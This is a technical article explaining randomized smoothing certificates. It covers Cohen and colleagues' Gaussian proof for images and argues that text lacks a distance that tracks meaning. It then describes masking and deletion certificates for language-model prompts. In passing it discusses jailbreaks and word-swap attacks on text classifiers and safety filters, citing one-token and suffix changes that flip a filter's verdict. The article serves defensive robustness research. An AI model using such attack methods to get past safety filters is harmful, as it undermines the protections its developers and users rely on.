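# Why text lacks a natural distance and noise distribution for certifying language-model prompts

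## How randomized smoothing works for images

Randomized smoothing is a method for proving that a classifier's answer stays the same when someone changes its input by a limited amount. Researchers developed it for images around 2019. An attacker can make a neural network misclassify a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and most early defences failed once somebody designed a stronger attack. Language models have a related problem with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give an answer that its developers trained it to refuse. There are too many possible wordings to test them all, so a proof that covers every prompt near a given one would be useful. But text has no agreed distance that tracks meaning, and no equivalent of the Gaussian noise used for images.

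A neural network receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. Adding a small amount to any of these numbers still gives an image, and Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared differences) measures how far apart two images are. A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and adding 0.1 to a token is meaningless. The model does turn each token into a vector of numbers, called an embedding. Embeddings allow some of the same arithmetic, but they have their own problems.

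### Certificates and tests

The standard definition of an attack includes a distance. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) calls a changed input x′ an adversarial example when d(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x) ≠ f(x′), where f is the model, d is some distance and ε is a small threshold. One way to look for such inputs is to run the known attacks. A successful attack shows that the model is vulnerable, but if every attack fails, the model may be robust or the right attack may not have been tried yet. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a series of defences that seemed to withstand the attacks of their day until later attacks broke them.

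A certificate is a proof that a model's answer stays the same for every input in a stated set, called the neighbourhood, including inputs changed in ways nobody has thought of. When the neighbourhood is everything within some distance of the original input, the certified radius is the largest distance up to which the proof holds. A certificate does not show that the answer is correct, so a model that calls a dog a cat throughout the neighbourhood can still be certified.

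One way to seek such proofs is to analyse the network itself. As of 2019, no exact method of this kind had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations, and the looser methods that worked on larger networks either assumed particular architectures or needed heavy customization for new ones. Randomized smoothing avoids this analysis by building a new, smoothed model from the original classifier f, which is called the base model. The smoothed model runs f on many noisy copies of the input and returns the majority answer. The certificate applies to the smoothed model rather than to f.

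### The proof

Two earlier papers proved guarantees for this procedure, but the radii were smaller than necessary. Cohen and colleagues found the exact radius, and their argument is short when there are only two possible answers.

Randomized smoothing repeatedly runs the base model on noisy copies of an image x. It makes each copy by adding independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Let A be the most common answer, and let p_A be the probability that the base model gives A on a noisy copy of x. We assume for now that we know p_A exactly.

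Suppose an attacker replaces x with x + δ. The noisy copies now scatter around x + δ, and the smoothed model still answers A if the base model returns A on more than half of them. We can bound that fraction without running the base model on the new copies, because the two clouds of copies overlap and the base model gives the same answer at a given point whichever cloud the point came from. If it returns A on 99% of the first cloud, and the second cloud mostly overlaps the first, it cannot return other answers on nearly all of the second.

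To turn this into a number, we look among all functions that return A with probability at least p_A around x for the one that returns A least often around x + δ. This worst-case function labels as A a set of points with total probability p_A under the first cloud and as little probability as possible under the second. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best statistical test for telling two distributions apart, shows that we can build such a set by adding points in order of increasing likelihood ratio (the likelihood under the second cloud divided by the likelihood under the first) until their total probability under the first cloud reaches p_A.

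For two Gaussians with the same σ, the ratio at a point z (second cloud over first) is

exp(δ·z/σ² + constant).

The ratio rises as z moves in the direction of δ and does not change at right angles to δ. The points with the lowest ratio therefore fill a half-space, and the worst base model is a linear classifier with a boundary perpendicular to δ and A on the side where x lies.

What remains is a problem in one dimension. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The boundary lies at a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Moving the centre towards it by the length of δ, written ‖δ‖, leaves the worst base model returning A with probability

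Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This stays above one half exactly as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A),

which is the certified radius. With more than two classes the formula becomes R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_B is the probability of the runner-up. In practice Cohen and colleagues set p_B to 1 − p_A and are back at the simpler expression. *Position* (2025), a critical paper on what certified robustness is worth for security, still describes this worst-case route as the best-performing way to derive a smoothing certificate.

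Suppose σ is 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and p_A is 0.99. Then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. After a shift of length 1, even the worst base model still returns A on 63% of noisy copies. A shift of length 1.3, which is beyond R, could reduce that to 39%. A shift of length 1 can change one pixel by its full range of 255 intensity levels, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each.

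This argument doesn't depend on the network's layers, weights or training. The base model can be any function, even one that answers at random, because the worst-case bound covers every function that fits the observed p_A. The method therefore works on networks that nobody knows how to analyse.

The same generality makes the certificate conservative. Cohen and colleagues construct a base model on the number line that returns "no" in a band around zero and "yes" everywhere else. Its smoothed version returns "yes" everywhere, so no shift changes the answer. Yet the band's width can be chosen to make the certified radius at zero arbitrarily small. A small certified radius is therefore not evidence that an attack exists just outside it.

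### Estimating p_A by sampling

For a real network, p_A cannot be calculated exactly and has to be estimated, and an estimate that is too high would invalidate the proof. Cohen and colleagues first guess the winning answer from a small batch of noisy copies, 100 in their experiments. They then draw a fresh batch of 100,000 copies, count how often that answer appears, and use the count to compute a lower bound on p_A with the method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The bound is the value of p_A at which a count this high or higher would occur with probability α, the chance of error one is willing to accept. Replacing p_A with this bound in the formula gives a radius that is valid with probability at least 1 − α.

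If all n copies agree, the lower bound on p_A is α^(1/n). With 1,000 copies in full agreement and α at 0.001 (99.9% confidence), p_A is at least 0.993, and at σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.23. If 990 of the 1,000 agree, the observed share is 0.99 but the bound is only about 0.976, and the radius drops to just under 1. With 100,000 copies in full agreement, the radius is about 1.9, less than double the radius for 1,000 copies despite a hundred times the computation.

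*LipNeXt* (2026), a paper on a competing approach with deterministic guarantees, names two fundamental limits of smoothing: the small chance of a false certificate and the thousands of model runs needed for each image. It argues that even an error rate below 0.1% rules the method out where guarantees must be absolute. This is true by definition if "absolute" means zero errors. Otherwise the objection is weaker than it looks, because when all the samples get the same label, reducing the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of samples needed for the same bound. The number of runs is a more serious problem. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds in the 2019 experiments, and using a language model as the base model would mean running it thousands of times for each input.

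Answering without certifying takes much less computation. With 100 noisy copies of each image, the smoothed ImageNet classifier needed 0.15 seconds per image. It abstains when the vote is too close to call, which happened on 12% of images at that sample size. Even inside the certified radius, an attacker can force an abstention by shifting the image so that the vote comes close to one half, although the shift cannot produce a wrong answer.

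### Results on ImageNet

ImageNet is a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories. The usual measure is certified accuracy at a given radius, the share of test images that the smoothed model both classifies correctly and certifies at that radius or beyond. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at radius 0.5, when no other certified defence had worked on ImageNet. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports 74% at the same radius. That result comes from only 100 images, so its standard error is more than four percentage points, but this is far too small to explain the 25-point difference.

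The 2019 results also show that accuracy falls when noise is increased to certify larger radii. At σ = 0.25, the smoothed model classified 67% of unaltered images correctly. At σ = 1.0, the setting that performed best at radius 3, it classified 44% correctly, and only 12% had a certificate at that radius. More noise increases the radius for a given p_A, but it also obscures the image, which lowers p_A.

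### What the Gaussian does

Gaussian noise serves several separate purposes in randomized smoothing, which are easy to overlook because one familiar distribution serves them all. Anyone adapting the proof to another kind of input has to find something that serves each purpose, or manage without it.

1. The noise has the same shape around every input. In general a noise kernel p(z|x) gives the probability that input x turns into noisy copy z, and for Gaussian noise this depends only on the difference z − x. One calculation then serves every image. The condition can be relaxed somewhat. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, prove that σ may vary from image to image provided it is constant throughout the certified neighbourhood, and they use a second smoothed model to certify that it is.

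2. The likelihood ratio between two centres has a closed form, and how the ratio varies over the noisy copies depends only on the distance between the centres, measured in units of σ. All shifts of the same length are equally dangerous in the worst case. Without this, the proof would have to check each possible shift separately, and there are infinitely many.

3. The support of the noise is the whole space, so any noisy copy of x could also have come from x + δ. If the noise stays within a bounded region, some copies of the shifted image land where no copy of the original could, and sampling around x gives no information about the base model there. Bounded noise can still yield certificates when the regions overlap enough, so for images this property is more a convenience than a necessity.

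4. One parameter, σ, sets the strength. It can take any positive value, and the radius scales with it directly.

5. Models can stay accurate under the noise. This does not come for free, since a network trained on clean photographs has never met anything like a heavily noised one. Cohen and colleagues trained the base model on noisy images. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, instead put a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that works by removing noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. Because the proof assumes nothing about the base model, the denoiser and the classifier together count as one. With no retraining of either part they certified 71% of ImageNet at radius 0.5.

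The last item is an empirical fact about pictures and networks, and no theorem guarantees it. A photograph is highly redundant, so its subject often stays recognizable under noise much larger than the change the certificate covers.

### Matching the noise to the distance

Euclidean distance enters only in the proof, through the Gaussian likelihood ratio. Cohen and colleagues show that the radius R cannot be increased using the observed class probabilities alone, because for any shift longer than R, the linear classifier from the proof has those same probabilities but its smoothed answer changes. Given only those probabilities, the largest set of changes that Gaussian noise can certify is therefore a Euclidean ball, so the choice of noise determines the neighbourhood.

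In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) worked out which noise suits which distance. They proved that for inputs on which the right answer barely wins the vote, the best noise has contours in the shape of a Wulff crystal. This crystal is a sphere for Euclidean distance, which fits Gaussian noise, and a cube for the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values), which fits uniform noise inside a cube. At ℓ1 radius 1 on ImageNet, uniform noise certified 49% of images, compared with 40% for Laplace noise, the earlier choice. At radius 4, the figures were 25% and 14%.

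Gaussian smoothing gives weaker guarantees under the ℓ∞ norm, the distance image researchers use most, which measures the largest change to any single pixel value. A common test lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 of the 255 intensity levels. If each of d numbers changes by at most ε, the whole change has Euclidean length at most ε√d, so dividing R by √d converts a Gaussian certificate to this norm. For a 224-by-224 colour image, √d is about 388, and the radius of 1.16 from the worked example shrinks to about three quarters of one intensity level. Certifying 8 levels at the same p_A would take a σ above 5 on pixels that range from 0 to 1, which is enough noise to make any picture unrecognisable.

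In February 2020, several groups showed that other noise distributions mostly cannot do better than Gaussian noise at certifying an ℓ∞ radius. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, prove that any additive noise that certifies a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every base model must have a variance that grows in proportion to d on at least 99% of the pixel values. The ℓ∞ radius obtained by dividing the Gaussian radius by √d is therefore close to the best available. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for noise that is independent and identically distributed across pixel values. The result of Yang and colleagues is broader and covers noise that varies freely from one input to the next. It applies only to certificates based solely on the class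 probabilities under noise, so certificates that use more information about the base model could still do better. One existing algorithm collects such information, but it runs about a hundred times slower.

These impossibility proofs use total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to the same event, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Blum and colleagues show that noise can protect every base model against a shift only if the total variation distance between the original and the shifted noise is small. This distance also gives a cruder certificate, because a shift cannot lower p_A by more than the distance. In the worked example, this bound certifies a radius of only about 0.66, compared with 1.16 from the full likelihood ratio.

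Yang and colleagues use the same quantity to restate what smoothing is. A smoothing scheme maps each input to a distribution over noisy copies. To be useful, it must give nearby inputs distributions that overlap so much that a clear vote cannot flip, while keeping those of distant inputs different enough for some classifier to tell apart. Very wide noise easily provides the overlap, but it makes the smoothed model return the same answer for everything. Both requirements depend on a distance between inputs, which somebody has to choose before searching for a suitable noise distribution.

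## Why no distance between prompts tracks meaning

The neighbourhood of a useful certificate has to meet two demands. The same-answer demand is that every prompt in the neighbourhood should deserve the same answer as the original. Otherwise, the certificate proves that the smoothed model answers at least one of them wrongly. The coverage demand is that the neighbourhood should contain the prompts an attacker can produce. Someone typing into a chatbot can reword a request in any way, while someone who hides instructions in a web page controls only the part of the prompt that comes from the page.

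Shrinking the neighbourhood makes the same-answer requirement easier to meet and the coverage requirement harder. A good distance would have a radius that meets both requirements. The usual candidates for text are edit counts and distances between embeddings, but with either one it is easy to find prompts for which no such radius exists.

### Counting edits

Hamming distance counts the positions at which two token sequences of equal length differ. Edit distance also allows insertions and deletions, so it can compare texts of different lengths. Both are easy to compute, but they place opposite requests next to each other. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards the Worst-Case Robustness of Large Language Models* that changing one token turns "how to make a bomb" into "how to make a cake". A safety filter should flag the first and pass the second, so the largest radius within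 which it should give the same answer is zero. Over a standard set of harmful requests, they put the average upper limit on this radius at about two tokens. Inserting "not" reverses an instruction, and a longer insertion can cancel one. In their example, adding the suffix "do not answer this question" to a harmful request can rightly change a filter's verdict to safe. Counting characters instead of tokens doesn't help, since one letter separates "bomb" from "tomb".

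Paraphrases cause the opposite problem. "Which steps go into building an explosive device" asks for the same thing as "how to make a bomb" but shares no words with it, so the word-level edit distance between them is eight. A neighbourhood of radius eight around the original would contain every sentence of up to eight words, on any subject.

### Distances between embeddings

An embedding model can turn a whole sentence into one vector, and the usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, and cosine distance is 1 minus this value. For vectors u and v of length one,

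‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2·cos θ,

where θ is the angle between them, so a minimum cosine similarity and a maximum Euclidean distance between embeddings define the same neighbourhood. This looks more promising than counting edits, because two sentences without a word in common can still have similar vectors.

Sentences with opposite meanings can also have similar vectors. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives the example of "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" and attributes their high similarity to how embedding models learn. These models learn a word's meaning from the words around it, and opposites tend to appear near the same words.

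Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, replaced between one and ten words in news texts and measured the cosine similarity to the original with the Universal Sentence Encoder, an embedding model that many attack programs used at the time. Antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as synonyms did. Even random common words left it above roughly 0.80, and attack programs often set their minimum similarity at 0.85 or lower. Other encoders gave similar results.

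Later models still have this problem. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compares a headline about a polar bear study and obesity with its negation and with a paraphrase that human raters scored 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. Most of the general-purpose embedding models tested failed to place the paraphrase clearly closer than the negation. *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation of Czech Sentence Embeddings* (2025) reports a broader failure than this single example. Its hardest tests compare paraphrases in very different words with sentences that look like the paraphrase but mean something else. On two categories of these tests, no trained model did better than random vectors.

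The results also depend heavily on the model and the text. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) scores how similar a sentence is to its negation and to a lightly altered version of itself, then measures the overlap between the two sets of scores, from 0 (completely separate) to 1 (not separated at all). On one dataset, one model had an overlap of 0.02, while FastText, an older model, had an overlap of 0.67 and rated the negations as closer to the original than the light alterations were. A newer sentence encoder had an overlap of 0.98 on a different dataset. Separation also got worse as sentences got longer, which suggests that it would be poor for prompts of several paragraphs.

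*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (August 2026) complicates the common explanation that embeddings cannot represent negation. It examines software agents that accept a text if its cosine similarity to a reference is high enough. In naturally written test sentences, reversals keep most of the original's words and faithful restatements keep few, with an average word overlap (shared words divided by all distinct words in the two texts) of 0.715 for reversals and 0.062 for restatements. When the study matched the overlap, reversals' higher similarity to the original disappeared or flipped, and reversals moved the embedding more than restatements did in 29 of 36 comparisons. The embeddings therefore reflect negation to some extent, but word overlap affects them more.

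This changes the explanation of the problem more than its effect on a certificate, because an attacker has no reason to match the word overlap. A prompt that reverses the meaning but keeps most of the words stays inside the neighbourhood, which violates the same-answer demand. A restatement in new words may fall outside it, which violates the coverage demand. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* improves scores on negation benchmarks by training on examples that a language model wrote, but those scores are averages, and a certificate must hold for the worst prompt in the neighbourhood. An embedding model is also a neural network that can itself be attacked. Chiang and Lee describe an earlier experiment that searched for the antonym swaps that kept similarity highest.

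### Automatic checks and human judgement

Long before anyone tried to certify a chatbot, designers of attacks on text classifiers needed a way to decide whether two texts had the same meaning. Most of them used a minimum cosine similarity. Several studies between 2020 and 2023 examined how well this worked. The models they attacked are now old, but the studies are still useful because they compare automatic distances with human judgement.

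In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) tested TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two programs that swap words for supposed synonyms until a classifier makes a mistake. For each program and dataset pair, they drew 100 successful attacks and asked ten people per example whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70, both below the team's minimum of 4. The judges often disagreed, and on average only about five of the ten chose the most common rating. The wording of the question also mattered, because people tend to call two sentences "similar" when they share many words, even if the meanings differ.

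The team then looked for thresholds that would satisfy human judges. They raised TextFooler's minimum similarity between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9, set the minimum between sentences at 0.98, and added a grammar checker. Average ratings rose to about 4, and the attack's success rate on three sets of reviews fell from 85–93% to 5–14%. So a strict enough threshold can roughly meet the same-answer demand, at least for texts produced by swapping single words. Most of the drop in the success rate came from the check on individual words. Without that check, the rate returned to 53–87% across five datasets, compared with 23–45% without the sentence check. The strict version also covers much less, because a word-by-word check cannot be applied to a paraphrase with a different sentence structure.

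Chiang and Lee used WordNet, a database that lists the senses of English words and the synonyms for each sense, to check 26,600 word replacements in 4,140 texts altered by an attack called PWWS. Only 20.2% were synonyms in the sense that the sentence used, and another 75.4% were synonyms of some other sense. In "I highly recommend it", "commend" fits and "urge" doesn't, though WordNet lists both under "recommend". The analysis was automatic, and the software that identified the senses makes mistakes, but these are unlikely to account for three quarters of the swaps. Distances between word embeddings did little to catch the wrong-sense swaps. Chiang and Lee used embeddings already adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. These scored 0.98 at separating synonyms from antonyms, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but only 0.63 at separating synonyms of the right sense from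 synonyms of the wrong one.

In the largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people a selection from more than 3,000 short English reviews, some original and some altered by one of nine attacks. Participants recognised the sentiment of 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the altered texts. For the two worst attacks the figure was 55.4%, close to guessing between positive and negative. When participants saw both versions side by side, they rated how well the meaning was preserved at an average of 2.11 on a scale from 1 to 4.

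In the same study, the number of changed words had no detectable effect on whether participants still gave a text its original label, although they judged that texts with more changes preserved less of the meaning. A limit on the number of changed words is therefore a poor guide to whether the correct answer has changed.

These figures do not measure what share of the texts in a neighbourhood have a different right answer from the original, because the attack programs kept only texts that fooled a classifier, and changing a review's real sentiment is an easy way to do that. The share hardly matters for a certificate, since one prompt with a different right answer is enough to make the guarantee wrong.

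### The comparison with images

Euclidean distance doesn't track meaning in images either. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the goldfinch in one photograph with a pineapple and the hermit crab in another with a strawberry. The new pictures were distances of 19 and 22 from the originals. Random noise that moved the images the same distance was imperceptible.

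A model can fail in two ways. It is too sensitive if its answer changes when the true label doesn't, and too invariant if its answer stays the same when the true label changes. Let ε* be the distance from an image to the nearest image with a different true label. If a model is robust only up to ε*, it may still be too sensitive to larger harmless changes. If it is robust beyond ε*, it must be wrong about that nearest image. When a distance doesn't track the true labels, no radius avoids both failures.

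To show that this happens in practice, they used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. A program altered 100 digits within this limit, one of the researchers altered 50 by hand, and 40 people labelled the results. At least 70% of the raters agreed on a new digit for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones. A model with a certified accuracy of 87% at this radius agreed with the human labels on only 63% of the program's images and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was mathematically correct, but the images it covered included digits that people read differently.

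A change of 0.4, however, is about 100 of the 255 intensity levels, and the common test for photographs allows only 8. Smaller changes can sometimes alter what an image shows. Tramèr and colleagues cite a case in which a change of 16 levels made a cat look like a shower curtain, and a change of small Euclidean length can remove a small object. But most radii certified on ImageNet are between 0.5 and 3, well below the 19 it took to swap the goldfinch for a pineapple. Small neighbourhoods of images therefore mostly meet the same-answer demand. They cover only some of the possible attacks, but these include the unnoticeable changes that first caused concern.

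Text has no equivalent of such a neighbourhood. As Morris and colleagues observe, two different texts are always at least slightly distinguishable. Look-alike letters from another alphabet are an exception, though software can convert them to a standard form before the model processes them. There is also nothing between two words such as "bomb" and "cake", so the smallest possible change to a token sequence replaces, adds or removes a whole token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a prompt of 20 tokens has about two million neighbours at Hamming distance 1, and no smaller radius contains any other prompt.

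The length of a text can also change, whereas every image that a classifier receives has the same number of pixels. Inserting one token near the start moves all later tokens by one position, so Hamming distance may count nearly the whole text as different. A single typing error can have the same effect, because the tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) may split the misspelt word into several pieces. The distance between two texts therefore depends partly on the model's tokenizer. The same string can also correspond to several token sequences, and models respond differently to them. Chen and colleagues strengthened an existing attack just by dividing the text identically during the search for the attack and the final run, which lowered the measured robustness of most defences that don't use random noise by more than 30%.

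Finally, the meaning of a sentence depends on its context. "How do I kill it?" should get a different answer after a question about a frozen computer program than after a complaint about a neighbour's dog. A distance computed only from the last message would be zero between these two requests.

### Judged similarity and the metric axioms

In mathematics, a distance is a metric if it satisfies three axioms:

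1. d(x, y) is zero when x and y are identical and positive otherwise.
2. It is symmetric, so d(x, y) = d(y, x).
3. It obeys the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), so a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

Hamming and edit distance satisfy all three. Cosine distance fails the triangle inequality. For three vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, neighboring vectors are about 0.29 apart, but the first and last are 1 apart, which is more than the sum of the two steps.

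Human judgements of similarity may not form a metric. In his classic 1977 paper *Features of Similarity*, the psychologist Amos Tversky reported that people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China to North Korea, which breaks symmetry. He also argued against the triangle inequality on the grounds that Jamaica resembles Cuba in location and Cuba resembles Russia in politics, but Jamaica and Russia have little in common.

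Similarity in meaning between prompts can depend on the direction of comparison. Any good answer to "name a mammal that lays eggs" is also a good answer to "name a mammal", but most good answers to the shorter prompt fail the longer one. Small rewordings can also add up to a different meaning. "How do I get my neighbour to stop making noise?" is close to "How do I make my neighbour be quiet?", which is close to "How do I silence my neighbour?", but a reader might take the last question as a threat.

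A certificate is still possible without a metric, because it requires only a set of changed prompts and a lower bound on how often the base model gives the winning answer on noisy copies of any prompt in that set. Chen and colleagues state their certification problem for "some distance metric", but the distance only determines which changed prompts belong to the set. A metric is convenient because it describes the set with one number and lets researchers compare results.

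Chains of rewordings limit what certificates can achieve. If every prompt had a certificate covering all its small rewordings, the smoothed model would give the same answer to every prompt in a chain, even when the first and last should get different answers. A model that answers both ends correctly must therefore leave at least one prompt without a certificate that covers the next. The same is true of images, since a gradual blend of a dog into a cat passes through pictures that cannot be certified. But the blend takes many small steps, whereas changing "bomb" to "cake" takes a single word substitution.

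The total variation distance between distributions of noisy copies obeys the triangle inequality, no matter how people judge the prompts. Noise that gives close paraphrases similar distributions therefore also gives similar distributions to the two ends of a short chain of paraphrases. If each rewording changes the distribution by at most 0.1, four rewordings change it by at most 0.4. With p_A at 0.99, the base model would still return the original answer on at least 59% of noisy copies of the fourth rewording, so the certificate would cover that rewording whether or not it still meant the same as the original.

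### Distance relative to a task

One reply is that nobody needs a general measure of meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues count an altered text as valid if people still see the properties that matter for the task, which for a classifier means the label. A safety filter has only two labels, so "how to make a cake" and "how to make a pie" can be neighbours even though the recipes differ. Texts with the same meaning can also need different labels. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from early modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" may keep a passage's meaning but changes its correct label, so even a perfect measure of meaning would give this classifier the wrong neighbourhoods.

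Whether two prompts should get the same answer depends on the task, but a distance fitted to a task is no easier to find. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the true labels if, for every input x, all inputs with the same label as x are closer to x than any input with a different label. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the task without error, because anyone who had it could label every input correctly by comparing it with one correctly labelled example from each class and choosing the label of the nearest. For a safety filter, one harmful and one harmless prompt would be enough to classify all others, so anyone who had the distance would no longer need the filter.

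A certificate can work without full alignment if it uses a set of changes that someone has checked don't change the right answer, such as different capitalisation or an added "please". The coverage demand is then met only against attackers who limit themselves to those changes.

How much the prompts in a neighbourhood can vary while still requiring the same answer depends on how many different answers the task has. The question of whether to refuse a request has two answers, and large groups of prompts share each of them. Most tasks people give a language model allow less variation. If the prompt is "Translate into French: the meeting is on Tuesday", changing "Tuesday" to "Thursday" changes the correct translation. The neighbourhood can therefore include different wordings of the instruction, but almost no changes to the sentence being translated.

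## Certificates that count changed tokens

The number of edits between two texts is a poor measure of how much their meanings differ, but it can be used in proofs. Several methods therefore use the edit count as their distance, with noise that suits it as Gaussian noise suits Euclidean distance. Their certificates guarantee that the smoothed model gives the same answer to every text within r word changes of the original.

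The first such proofs came from research on other kinds of data. In 2019, Lee, Yuan and colleagues showed in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* that smoothing also works for inputs made of discrete values. Their noise replaces each value with a different random one at a fixed probability, and the certificate holds for up to a certain number of changed values, however much each one changes. In 2020, Levine and Feizi introduced randomized ablation, which shows the base model a few randomly chosen pixels and blanks out the rest instead of replacing them with random values. It works well against attacks that completely change a handful of pixels, because most noisy copies contain none of those pixels.

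### Hiding most of the words

RanMASK, which Zeng and colleagues published in 2023, applies randomized ablation to text. Its masking noise keeps a fixed number k of a text's n words, at random positions, and replaces the others with a mask symbol. The base model labels many such copies, and the majority label becomes the prediction.

Suppose an attacker swaps d of the n words for others, and the noise keeps the same k positions in both texts. If no changed word is among them, the two noisy copies are identical and the base model treats them alike. There are C(n,k) ways to choose the positions, and C(n−d,k) of them avoid every changed word. The share of copies that show at least one changed word is therefore

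1 − C(n−d,k)/C(n,k).

In the worst case, the base model returns the winning answer A on all of these copies of the original text and on none of those of the changed text. The attacker can thus lower p_A by at most this share, called the shift. With two possible answers, the certificate holds as long as p_A minus the shift is above one half.

The shift is also the total variation distance between the two sets of noisy copies. For Gaussian noise, a bound based on this distance gave a smaller radius than the full likelihood ratio. For masking noise, the two bounds are equal. A copy that shows a changed word can come from only one of the two texts, and a copy that shows none is equally likely to come from either. The likelihood ratio can therefore only be zero, one or infinite, and no method can derive a larger radius from p_A alone.

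If the noise keeps 2 words of a 20-word text, there are 190 possible pairs of kept words. When the attacker changes five words, 105 pairs avoid them, so the shift is 85/190, or 0.447. With p_A at 0.95, the base model still returns A on at least 50.3% of copies. Changing a sixth word raises the shift to 0.521, which could lower that share to 42.9%. The certificate therefore covers five changed words, a quarter of the text. But to get it, the base model has to return A on 95% of copies of the original text with 18 of the 20 words hidden.

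With only 190 pairs, one could run the base model on all of them and compute p_A exactly, which is impossible with Gaussian noise. But keeping 10 words out of 100 gives about 17 trillion combinations, so for longer texts p_A has to be estimated by sampling.

The radius also has a ceiling, because the shift must stay below one half even if the base model never errs. A Gaussian certificate, by contrast, grows without limit as p_A approaches 1. Changing one word produces a shift of k/n, so certifying even one change requires hiding more than half of the text. If 90% of a long text is hidden, the certificate can cover at most 6 changed words, and if 95% is hidden, at most 13.

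These limits depend on the share of words hidden and barely on the length of the text. A text of 200 words with 20 kept and p_A at 0.95 also gets a radius of five. Longer texts get a larger radius only if the base model can work with a larger share of the words hidden.

### Deleting words instead

A masked copy has as many positions as the original text. A text of 20 words and one of 21 therefore have no masked copies in common, so the certificate gives no guarantee against the insertion of even one word.

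Deleting words solves this problem. In 2023 Huang, Marchant and colleagues introduced RS-Del, which removes each token with a fixed probability p_del and closes the gaps. They used it to detect malicious software, a task with two classes. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extended the proof to any number of classes and applied it to text. Suppose one prompt is "how to make a cake" and another is "please tell me how to make a cake". Whenever the noise deletes "please tell me" from the second prompt, what remains could equally be a noisy copy of the first. The noisy copies don't record positions, so it doesn't matter that the extra words shifted the others.

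The proof starts from the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. If the noise deletes everything outside this shared sequence, the two texts produce matching copies. When an attacker substitutes r words, the chance that the noise deletes all r of them is p_del^r, so p_A can fall by at most 1 − p_del^r. Setting the runner-up's probability to 1 − p_A, as before, gives the certified radius

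r = log(1.5 − p_A) / log(p_del), rounded down.

Substitutions weaken this bound more than insertions or deletions do, so the same radius covers any mixture of up to r substitutions, insertions and deletions. With p_del at 0.9 and p_A at 0.95, the radius is five words. Masking 90% of the words also gives a radius of five, but the deletion certificate covers many more texts because it includes texts of other lengths. Unlike the masking bound, the deletion bound may be loose, because different deletions can produce the same copy when a word occurs twice, and the proof doesn't use this.

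An attacker who can make only one kind of edit is easier to guard against. Under Huang and colleagues' formulas for such attackers, the certificate in this example covers either 6 added words or 21 removed words. Removal is less dangerous because the noise often removes the same words, so the base model has already been run on copies of the original without them. The larger limit for removals helps a filter that receives a prompt to which someone may have added words. Removing those words would restore the original prompt, so a certificate for the received prompt guarantees that adding up to 21 words has not changed the filter's answer.

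Edit counts can also include swaps of neighbouring tokens. He, Yin and colleagues (2025) use such a distance in *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing*, but they use it to certify models against backdoors that an attacker has planted in the model itself.

### Deletion rates that depend on length

A fixed deletion rate of 90% keeps about four words of a 40-word news item but about 90 words of a 900-word review, which is often more than the base model needs. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) instead try to keep roughly the same number of words from every text. For a text of length |x|, the deletion rate is 1 − k/|x|, where k is the intended number of kept words, or a set minimum if that is higher. In their experiments on film reviews, which average 231 words, k is 23 and the minimum is 90%. The rate for a 920-word review is then 97.5%, which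 raises the ceiling on the radius from 6 words to 27 under the fixed-rate formula.

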